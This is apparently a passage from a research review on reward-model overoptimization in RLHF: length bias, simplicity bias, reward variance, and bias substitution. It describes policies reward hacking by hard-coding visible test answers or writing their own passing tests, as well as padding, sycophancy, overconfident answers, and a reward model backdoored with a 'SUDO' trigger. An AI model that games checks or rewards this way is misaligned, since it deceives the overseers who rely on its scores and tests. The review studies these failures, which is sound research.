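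For each combination, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, with the same settings, and divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helps predict how well optimization against the proxy works, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

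If a proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of any gain in proxy reward also appeared in the gold reward, as in the linear example. The share would be half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. Some of the 90 combinations were far from this pattern. When the reward model trained on clean labels served as gold, the gold reward hardly declined under best-of-n. When the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as gold, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

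Accuracy also predicts better when the test pairs resemble the answers that optimization will produce. The most informative pairs compare a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and one of the best answers with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pairs differ because PPO optimizes harder and moves the policy further toward answers with high gold rewards. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's probabilities match how often it is right, predicted almost nothing.

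The 90 combinations involve only ten reward models, so they are not independent evidence. Flipping labels at random also makes a reward model noisier without introducing any particular systematic error. The ten models may therefore have differed less in the kinds of features they relied on than reward models trained on different preference data would. Wang and colleagues compared two equally accurate reward models that failed in very different ways, which suggests that accuracy can miss large differences between models.

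### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward model can also be accurate but slow to train against. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. They prove that raising the average reward by a given amount takes a minimum training time proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

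A policy learns slowly when its answers all get about the same score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it scores likely answers close enough together.

In their main experiment, the policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold reward itself. After one pass through the prompts, these were the correlations with the gain in gold reward:

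| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

There were only six reward models, and one was deliberately designed to be both perfectly accurate and slow, which pulls the correlations with accuracy down. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

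Razin and colleagues also found that in the first few passes, a policy could gain more gold reward by training on a proxy with high variance than by training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxy than under direct training, and could fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the model that had the highest variance for every policy raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gold gains. Reward variance therefore predicts how quickly a policy improves early on, but not when the gold reward will start to fall.

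Concentration could affect reward variance, because if one feature accounts for nearly all of the score, the variance depends on how much the policy varies that feature. Suppose the feature is whether an answer uses bullet points. Its variance is 0.25 for a policy that uses them half the time, but about 0.01 for one that uses them 99% of the time, which makes the minimum training time about three times as long. If the reward is spread across many features, low variance in one matters much less because the others still separate the answers. Training against a concentrated reward could therefore be fast for one policy and slow for another. Anyone comparing concentrated and spread-out rewards would need to measure reward variance too, or they could mistake fast learning for exploitability.

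### How many kinds of quality a reward model represents

The number of kinds of quality a reward model can recognize is a more direct alternative to concentration as a predictor of failure. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, MRMBench, to measure this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each one, they freeze the reward model and train a simple linear classifier to predict, from its final activations, how people labeled an answer. A high score means the activations contain the relevant information.

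Huo and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with how well a policy performs after PPO training. They also find that reward models often fail to capture several dimensions at once. For example, UltraRM-13B scored 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness in the easier version of the test, which has two labels per dimension.

However, the benchmark doesn't measure what the reward score depends on, because each classifier applies its own weights to the activations instead of using the reward vector. A reward model whose activations clearly distinguish correct from incorrect answers could do well on MRMBench even if that distinction had no effect on its reward, which depended only on length. Much of the information is also present before any preference training. An ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model averaged 75.2%, compared with 79.6% for the best reward model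 of the same size.

Some of the scores may not reflect the reward models at all. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as would be expected if each classifier had learned to always choose the more common label.

Huo and colleagues' second method is meant to show which dimensions a particular score relies on. They group labeled answers into clusters by their activations and measure how close a new answer's activations are to the clusters for each dimension. A short distance is supposed to mean that the reward model is relying on that dimension. But this calculation also leaves out the reward vector, so it has the same weakness. Feature attributions come closer to measuring reliance.

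### The training run matters too

The predictors so far have mostly been properties of the reward model or its data. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show that much can also depend on the rest of the training setup. They trained Qwen3 models to solve programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes. In one version, the policy could write its own test function and make it pass. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the visible example tests. The study used no learned reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models, but it includes 325 training runs across 33 recipes (combinations of starting model, prompt order and training settings).

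Hacking was defined as starting at the first training step where at least half of the policy's answers exploited the loophole. A policy that cheated more often before training did not necessarily start hacking sooner. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt or the order of the prompts substantially shifted when hacking started. More answers per prompt tended to make it start earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole by chance. Putting easy problems first also made it start earlier than many other orderings did.

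Deng and colleagues predicted the onset of hacking with a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It does not model the network's parameters. At each step, it samples a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities, including how a rewarded hack on one prompt affects the others. The researchers fitted these effects on ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model.

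The simulator predicted the median onset with a typical error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true medians. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe had an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose prompt orders. In real training runs, these orders delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard ones.

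If the onset can shift this much while the loophole stays the same, no property of a reward model can predict it alone. Any test of concentration would therefore have to compare reward models using the same policy, prompts and training settings. A single run for each would reveal little, since even five runs of one recipe gave only a rough estimate of its typical onset. Training against a learned reward model may be less erratic, because the policy doesn't have to discover one specific trick, but that would need checking.

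### Watching where the gains come from

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained on a single score improves whichever quality the score is most sensitive to, at the expense of the others. This idea is close to the concentration hypothesis. To counter the problem, they keep several scores separate during training and watch how the balance between them changes.

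One method uses a preference model that compares two answers along k learned dimensions, usually three. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the method scores each answer on each dimension by how well it does against the other seven. It then puts the dimensions on a common scale, so that none counts for more just because its numbers are larger, and adds up each answer's scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

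To detect hacking, the method computes each dimension's share of the total variance among the answers, before any rescaling, and compares the shares with those at the start of training:

drift = Σ share_now × log(share_now / share_at_start)

Suppose three dimensions each start with a third of the variance. If one dimension's share grows to 65% and the others shrink to 17.5% each, the drift is 0.21. That is just above 0.2, the level at which a controller lowers the weights of dimensions whose shares have grown, raises the weights of those whose shares have shrunk, and strengthens the KL penalty.

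This number tracks the policy's answers, and it can be high even if the reward model relies on many features. It can also rise when the variance becomes more evenly spread, so it isn't quite a measure of concentration. For example, if the shares start at 80%, 10% and 10% and then become equal, the drift is 0.51. A policy that has fully exploited a dimension may also show little variance there. Once every answer is as long as possible, the answers no longer differ in length, so a length dimension would have a smaller share than before. The controller would then give length more weight.

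The policy trained with the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers with reference answers. A similar method with an ordinary reward model reached 41.9%. Without the controller, the win rate was 3.7 points lower after three passes through the prompts and 8.7 points lower after five.

It is less clear that the controller worked for the reason given. With it switched off, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third pass, and 0.18 with a smaller preference model, both below the 0.2 needed to trigger it. Unless drift was higher earlier in training, the controller could not have made a difference by then, and the 3.7 points must come from something else, such as chance variation between runs.

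Umer and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions. These are the results with the larger preference model:

| Dimensions | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| 2 | 51.9% | 1,671 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 1,600 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 1,612 |
| 6 | 55.7% | 1,648 |

Going from one dimension to three raised win rates a great deal, and adding more didn't. This could be because a reward with several parts is harder to exploit, or because a preference model with more dimensions can represent people's judgments better. For example, it can represent cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can express. The experiment doesn't hold accuracy fixed, so it can't separate the two explanations. The number of output dimensions is also weak evidence of how many internal features each dimension depends on.

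Another experiment by Umer and colleagues comes closer to testing concentration, because it keeps the same preference model and starting policy and changes only how the dimensions are combined. They replaced the separate scale for each dimension with one scale for all three, which lets the dimension with the largest numbers dominate the total. The length-adjusted win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.3%, and the average answer grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. With the smaller preference model, the win rate fell by a similar amount and answers grew by nearly 500 tokens.

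With the larger preference model, the unadjusted win rate barely moved, from 48.3% to 47.9%, so nearly all of the measured harm is extra length. This fits the weaker version of the hypothesis, that a dominant feature leads to a recognizable kind of failure, better than the stronger version. Testing the stronger version would require measuring how much a single dimension dominated under each scaling and comparing the gold reward at several KL budgets instead of at the end of one training run.

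## What happens when one cue dominates the reward?

Umer and colleagues made one dimension dominate by dropping a rescaling step. Ordinary preference training can produce a similar imbalance by accident. Several properties of an answer may help predict which answer people chose, but the training loss doesn't require a reward model to use them all. Experiments on other neural networks suggest it may use only the easiest to learn.

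### Why training may settle on one cue

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial data with 50 features, each enough on its own to classify every example correctly. In the one simple feature, positive values meant one class and negative values the other. The other 49 were more complex, with values in five bands that alternated between the two classes, so a network needed four cut-off points to use any one of them.

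To test which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the class. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features at once made no difference, and neither did shuffling 249 of them in a larger version of the test. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because the same kinds of network still classified everything correctly when the researchers removed the simple feature from the data.

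The networks relied on the simple feature even in another dataset where it could predict only 95% of the labels and every complex feature could predict all of them. They got about 95% of new examples right, and trying many different training settings didn't help. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on vehicles alone.

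Networks like these are easy to fool. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would make a network misclassify any input it was added to. On the artificial data, 99.6% of the change fell on the simple feature, and essentially the same change fooled different kinds of network. A classifier that weighted all the features equally could withstand changes that grow with the square root of the number of features. With 50 features, it could withstand changes roughly seven times as large as a classifier that used only one.

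This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which an optimizer with a limit on the sum of squared changes gained the same from a concentrated reward as from a spread-out one. In Shah and colleagues' data, all the features agree about the class, so adding them up moves each example further from the classifier's threshold. The attacker can move the score at least as much as before, but must move it further to change the classification. A policy has no threshold to cross, so the extra distance wouldn't protect a reward model. Adding up features that agree could still average out their individual errors, but that would make the reward model more accurate, and the stronger version of the hypothesis compares equally accurate reward models.

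Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which already represent a great deal about a text, so their simplicity bias may be milder.

### How much data it takes to get past a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will move on from a simple feature to a richer one. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, then correct whatever the rule gets wrong. The best rule is the one with the lowest total:

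total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

The extra bits are those a label needs beyond what a perfect predictor would require. You describe the rule only once but use extra bits to correct every label, so a larger dataset favors more accurate rules, even complicated ones.

Take three invented rules for preference data. Choosing the longer answer takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per label. Choosing the more accurate answer takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.2. Choosing by accuracy and also by the habits of the particular annotators takes 11,000 bits and costs 0.1. These are the totals:

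| Rule | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | **600** | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Accuracy | 1,200 | **3,000** | 201,000 |
| Accuracy and annotators' habits | 11,100 | 12,000 | **111,000** |

The learner selects the length rule up to 3,000 comparisons, the accuracy rule from there to 100,000, and beyond that the rule that includes the annotators' habits. This last rule predicts these annotators best but could fail with different ones, so adding data first makes the learner more robust and then less robust.

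Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. Networks had to tell whether a digit was less than or greater than 5, and could use its shape, its color or a watermark at the edge of the image. Color was easy to use but unreliable. The watermarks predicted the label well, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them. The researchers estimated how much information it takes to describe each rule from how slowly a network learned from that feature alone.

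As the dataset grew, the networks switched from color to shape in one experiment and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed dataset sizes for these switches had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched earlier when color was less reliable and later when there were more watermark patterns. But they switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, while a reward model can mix many partly informative cues.

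The switch to watermarks shows that relying on more features is not always safer. By using the watermarks, a more complicated part of the image, the networks became more accurate on familiar data but less reliable on data where the watermarks no longer matched the labels. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because the network already contains part of what it needs to use them. A pretrained reward model might therefore need less data to stop relying on length as a shortcut, but it might also learn annotators' habits sooner.

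### Length in the reward models of 2023

Length is the best-studied case of one cue dominating real reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies based on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. They used three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgments of answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogue in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

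| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
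| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The preference data only mildly favored longer answers, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. To see why, the researchers tracked the score difference between the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs, it stayed near zero throughout training. Where it was large, it tended to favor the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one. As simplicity bias would predict, the reward models learned the easy, length-related pairs and little else.

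The last two rows of the table come from comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket, and averaged these increases, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average is the part of the reward gain not due to length. The rest comes from the policy writing more answers in the longer buckets.

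Suppose there are only two buckets. Before training, 80% of answers are short, with an average reward of 0, and 20% are long, with an average reward of 1, so the overall average is 0.2. After training, 20% are short and average 0.1, and 80% are long and average 1.1. The overall average is now 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each bucket the reward rose by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain came from something other than length and 86% from the shift to longer answers.

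Singhal and colleagues report that length explains 70% to 90% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, though the shares in their table imply a range of 73% to 98%. The 98% is the least certain figure, because the trained WebGPT policy wrote such longer answers than the starting one that few length buckets held answers from both. With a stronger KL penalty, there was more overlap, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. The method also attributes to length any gain from things that come with it, such as additional facts.

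Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, which they used for WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 312 scores 0. They compared the resulting policies with the starting ones, using OpenAI models to stand in for human judges:

| Win rate against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
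|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A bias toward long answers among the judges may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting policy, while picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did not. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its answers with description rather than repetition, which the starting model would rarely write. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%, even though the answers were longer.

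A reward based only on length, a single surface cue, worked about as well as the learned rewards. One reason is that a policy gains nothing by going past the target length, and the researchers chose targets that kept answers from getting too long. This fits the theoretical result that concentration can protect a reward if the dominant feature soon stops increasing it. A reward that kept rising with length might have done much worse. The experiment compares policies only at the end of training, so it can't show which reward's gold peak comes first.

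### Length without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The trained policy still implies a reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

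In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment methods and seven KL penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. For each model, they measured how well length alone explained the variation in the implied reward.

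Length explained more of the variation in the smaller models, especially the smallest, and under tighter KL budgets. The researchers hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or little room to change, depends more on simple features. However, the implied reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer, so it tends to grow with length even if the policy has learned nothing specific about length. The comparison between model sizes is therefore more informative than the strength of the correlation.

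The link between reliance on length and overoptimization is inconsistent. The 1-billion-parameter model relied most on length and began to deteriorate soonest, as the stronger version of the hypothesis predicts, although a small model is likely to have other weaknesses too. Across KL budgets, however, reliance on length was greatest under tight budgets, while quality declined under loose ones. By the time a policy's answers get worse, length may explain less of its implied reward than before. Rafailov and colleagues also found that correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization, so length can't have been the only thing the policies exploited.

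### Which cues affect current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four are recent models that score near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Three of these are from Skywork and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the other is from the Allen Institute for AI and has 8 billion. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

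Length no longer dominates reward the way it did in 2023. For answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged about 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The drop is large, although the prompts and the policies that wrote the answers were different.

The recent models can even be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school math problems and had a language model rewrite them at nearly three times the length. The DeBERTa model chose the short correct solution over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time, and the long correct solution 83.7% of the time. The recent models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, and the Allen Institute's model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers and Skywork's had curated their training data to remove a preference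 for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Yet across all the answers in RewardBench 2, every recent model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, so the direction of a length bias can depend on the test.

| Cue | Test | Result for the five reward models | Does a linear correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthen a correct math solution | Accuracy up 34 points for DeBERTa, down 8 to 25 for the others | Yes |
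| Confident wording | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer | Accuracy down 9 to 31 points | Yes |
| Position | Move the correct option within a list | Accuracy depends on position, most strongly for DeBERTa | Yes, for some models |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The wrong answer wins 24% to 63% of the time | No |
| Model style | Compare scores with how typical an answer is of a given language model | Average correlation about 0.1 in size, up to 0.4 for single models | No |

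The agreement test included only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those errors. When both answers were wrong, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored the hedged one higher on fewer than 1% of the math questions. Optimizing a policy against this reward would therefore favor answers that sound certain, even when they are wrong.

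To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues find the direction that separates the average activations of two sets of answers, such as hedged and direct ones. They remove that direction from an answer's activation vector before computing its score. In a reward model with a linear last layer, this is the same as removing the direction from the reward vector. Removing the direction for uncertainty cut the average penalty from about 23 points to nearly zero.

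The same approach failed for agreement. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model sided with users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also reduced how often correct suggestions helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement also carries useful information. They argue that the signal for model style depends too much on the prompt for any single direction to capture it.

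Whether a linear correction works depends on how separate a cue is from real quality, not on how much it affects the score. The penalty for hedging was large but easy to remove. Model style accounted for only about 1% of the variation in reward on average, but there was no simple way to remove it. A dominant cue may be a smaller problem in practice than several weak ones if developers can find and isolate it.

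### Which internal features are active in exploited answers?

The evidence so far concerns cues in the text. Beigi and colleagues, who split a reconstructed reward into sparse features, looked for the features involved in known hacks. They took answers that had earned a high proxy reward despite being bad, and computed an index for each feature:

index = (average contribution in hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

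They flagged features that added to the reward and had an index above 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and contributes 0.5 in hacked answers. Its index is 2.7, so they would flag it. A helpfulness feature that usually contributes 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 2.0 in hacked answers has an index of 0.2, so they wouldn't flag it, even though it adds four times as much to the reward in those answers.

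The method flagged 22 features for hacks that exploited length. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, eight responded to verbose elaboration, six to restatement, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. The method flagged 19 features for policies that refused harmless requests, and these responded to stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. So what looks like one cue in the text can involve about twenty features inside the network, and a reward can depend heavily on length without relying on only a few features.

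The combined contribution of the flagged features detected hacked answers better than the proxy reward or simple rules designed for each kind of hack. In a random pair of one hacked and one ordinary answer, the hacked one had the larger contribution 88% of the time for length hacks and 86% for excessive refusals. The equivalent figures were 68% and 71% for the proxy reward, and 79% and 63% for the simple rules.

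None of this can show that concentration caused the hacks. The researchers selected the features because they were unusually active in answers already labeled as hacked, and that search would find features whether the reward was concentrated or spread out. The index also doesn't depend on a feature's weight in the reward, because doubling the weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled hacks, so it can't detect kinds of hacks that nobody has seen yet.

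*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has a similar limitation, but one of its comparisons bears more directly on concentration. The researchers started with pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly, then tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the answers meant. To paraphrase the answers, they had GPT-4o reword the five words or word pieces in each one that most influenced the score, repeating this up to 15 times. On a harmlessness dataset, this reversed 31% to 53% of the rankings. Adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 27% to 76%.

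One of the four reward models had a backdoor, created by altering 10% of its training data so that the trigger word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. The trigger reversed 92.5% of this model's rankings, while paraphrasing reversed 30.7%. The researchers then suppressed the 200 sparse features that each kind of edit had increased the most. This restored 95% of the rankings reversed by the trigger but 35% of those reversed by paraphrasing, which suggests that the trigger works through a smaller set of features.

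Within one reward model, the more concentrated weakness was more reliable to exploit. But the trigger had a strong effect because someone had trained the model to respond to it. Ordinary training might produce features that are just as isolated but affect the score much less.

The study's main result is that a classifier can recognize reversed rankings from a separable set of sparse features. This is also less conclusive than it looks, because the classifier learned to tell edited pairs from unedited ones and may have picked up signs of editing instead of the cause of the reversal. For one Skywork model, its accuracy was 94.6% on paraphrases by GPT-4o but 72.5% on those by Claude, so some of the features it used probably reflected GPT-4o's writing style.

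### Predicting the direction of exploitation and its speed

If one spurious cue dominates a reward, a policy will probably produce more of that cue. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, answers grew more on datasets where reward correlated more strongly with length. They grew by 130% on WebGPT, which had the strongest correlation, 59% on RLCD, and 27% on Stack, which had the weakest. The share of the reward gain due to length followed the same order. Three datasets could line up this way by chance, and Stack's answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length. Still, someone who had examined only the reward model would have correctly predicted longer answers in all three cases.

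Predicting when the answers will get worse is harder. Length accounted for 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT and 47% on Stack, but both final policies beat their starting points 58% of the time. No experiment described here varied how much one cue dominated a reward model while holding the model's accuracy fixed and measuring the gold reward at each KL budget.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model lost an average of 27 points of accuracy when correct answers contained a hedge, so a policy trained against it should hedge less. The change would be faster in a policy that hedges in about half of its answers than in one that almost never does, as with the bullet points in the earlier example of reward variance. The harm depends on how often the policy had good reason to be unsure, which nobody can learn from the reward model alone.

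## What happens when the dominant cue is removed?

If a reward model is easy to exploit because one cue dominates its score, removing that cue should make it harder to exploit. Researchers have removed cues from many reward models, and their results can test this hypothesis, but only imperfectly, because removing a cue doesn't always spread the score more evenly across features. Suppose length supplies half of a score and five other features supply a tenth each. Removing length raises the participation ratio from 3.3 to 5. But if length supplies 50%, confidence 40% and accuracy 10%, removing length lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.5 and leaves a score that depends mostly on confidence.

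A policy may also start to exploit a cue it had not exploited before, even if the reward's weights on the remaining cues stay the same. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this reward bias substitution (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

### How subtracting one cue can raise another

Lamparth and colleagues first measure how much a score relies on each cue. They take a set of test answers with their scores r, and find the weights g_1, …, g_k that minimize the average of

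(r − g_1·cue_1 − … − g_k·cue_k)²

These least-squares weights are the reward's linear reliance on the cues. To remove length, one subtracts its fitted contribution:

edited reward = r − g_length × length

Repeating the fit on the same test answers then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so on these answers the correction removes only the length cue.

The policy's answers can still change in other ways, because cues are correlated in real text. Hedges add words, for example, so longer answers may tend to sound less confident. Suppose that length, confidence and quality are standard normal features of the starting model's answers. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The gold reward is quality alone, and the proxy reward is

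r = length + 0.5 × confidence + quality

The table shows the averages under the optimal policy. The first two columns use a KL penalty weight of 1, and the third uses a lower weight that returns the KL divergence to its original level.

| | Original reward | Length removed, same KL penalty | Length removed, same KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Length | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
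| Confidence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Quality | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

Under the original reward, the policy is no more confident than the starting model. Rewarding confidence raises it by 0.5, but rewarding length lowers it by the same amount, because longer answers hedge more. Without the length reward, the policy becomes 0.5 more confident than the starting model, even though the weight on confidence is still 0.5. If length and confidence were positively correlated instead, removing the length reward would make the policy less confident.

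Subtracting length lowers quality from 1.30 to 1.00 under the same KL penalty, because longer answers were also somewhat better. But it also shrinks the reward, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. At the original KL divergence, quality rises slightly, to 1.37. Lamparth and colleagues classify outcomes at a fixed penalty, though they advise researchers to report how much a correction changes the reward's scale. Comparisons of exploitability use equal KL budgets, and by that standard removing length helped, despite the increase in confidence.

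### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps, on prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They changed the reward to

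r − strength × (tokens / 100)

and ran four random seeds at each of three strengths: 0, 4 and 8. The runs at strength 0 are the control.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

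Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so the policy had probably not lost the underlying facts. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. The policy became more confident only when the reward also penalized length, even though Fein and colleagues had found that a Skywork reward model of this size strongly penalizes hedging, which suggests that training against one should make a policy more confident.

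The length penalty did not shift every cue correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on how often the trained policy changed its answer to agree with a user. The penalty might have been expected to encourage sycophancy because, in the 14,375 answers they examined from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

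This is good evidence that correcting one cue can shift another, but it doesn't cleanly test the removal of a dominant cue. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty strengths in advance and didn't match them to the reward model's reliance on length. That reliance may have been slight, as it was in the models Fein and colleagues tested. At a strength of 8, cutting 34 tokens earns 2.7 points. The penalty may therefore have made brevity a dominant cue in a reward that had depended little on length. If so, the experiment supports the hypothesis, because the more concentrated reward did more harm.

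It is also unclear whether higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, so brevity alone might have lowered accuracy.

### What a fixed test set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the edited reward:

| Gold reward | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue shifts |
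|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the length penalty as a harmful substitution, with factual accuracy standing in for the gold reward.

They then prove that scores computed on a fixed test set can't reliably distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the test includes the gold reward of every answer. In the proof, only the starting model changes. The test answers, the reward model and the correction stay the same, so every test score is identical even though the outcomes differ.

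Their formulas make it easy to construct an example. Let the proxy reward be length + confidence + quality, with quality as the gold reward and a KL penalty weight of 1. These are the effects of removing length for four starting models:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
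| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The outcome depends on the correlations in the starting model's answers. A test set of answers from other sources contains no information about those correlations, so a correction that works for one policy may fail for another.

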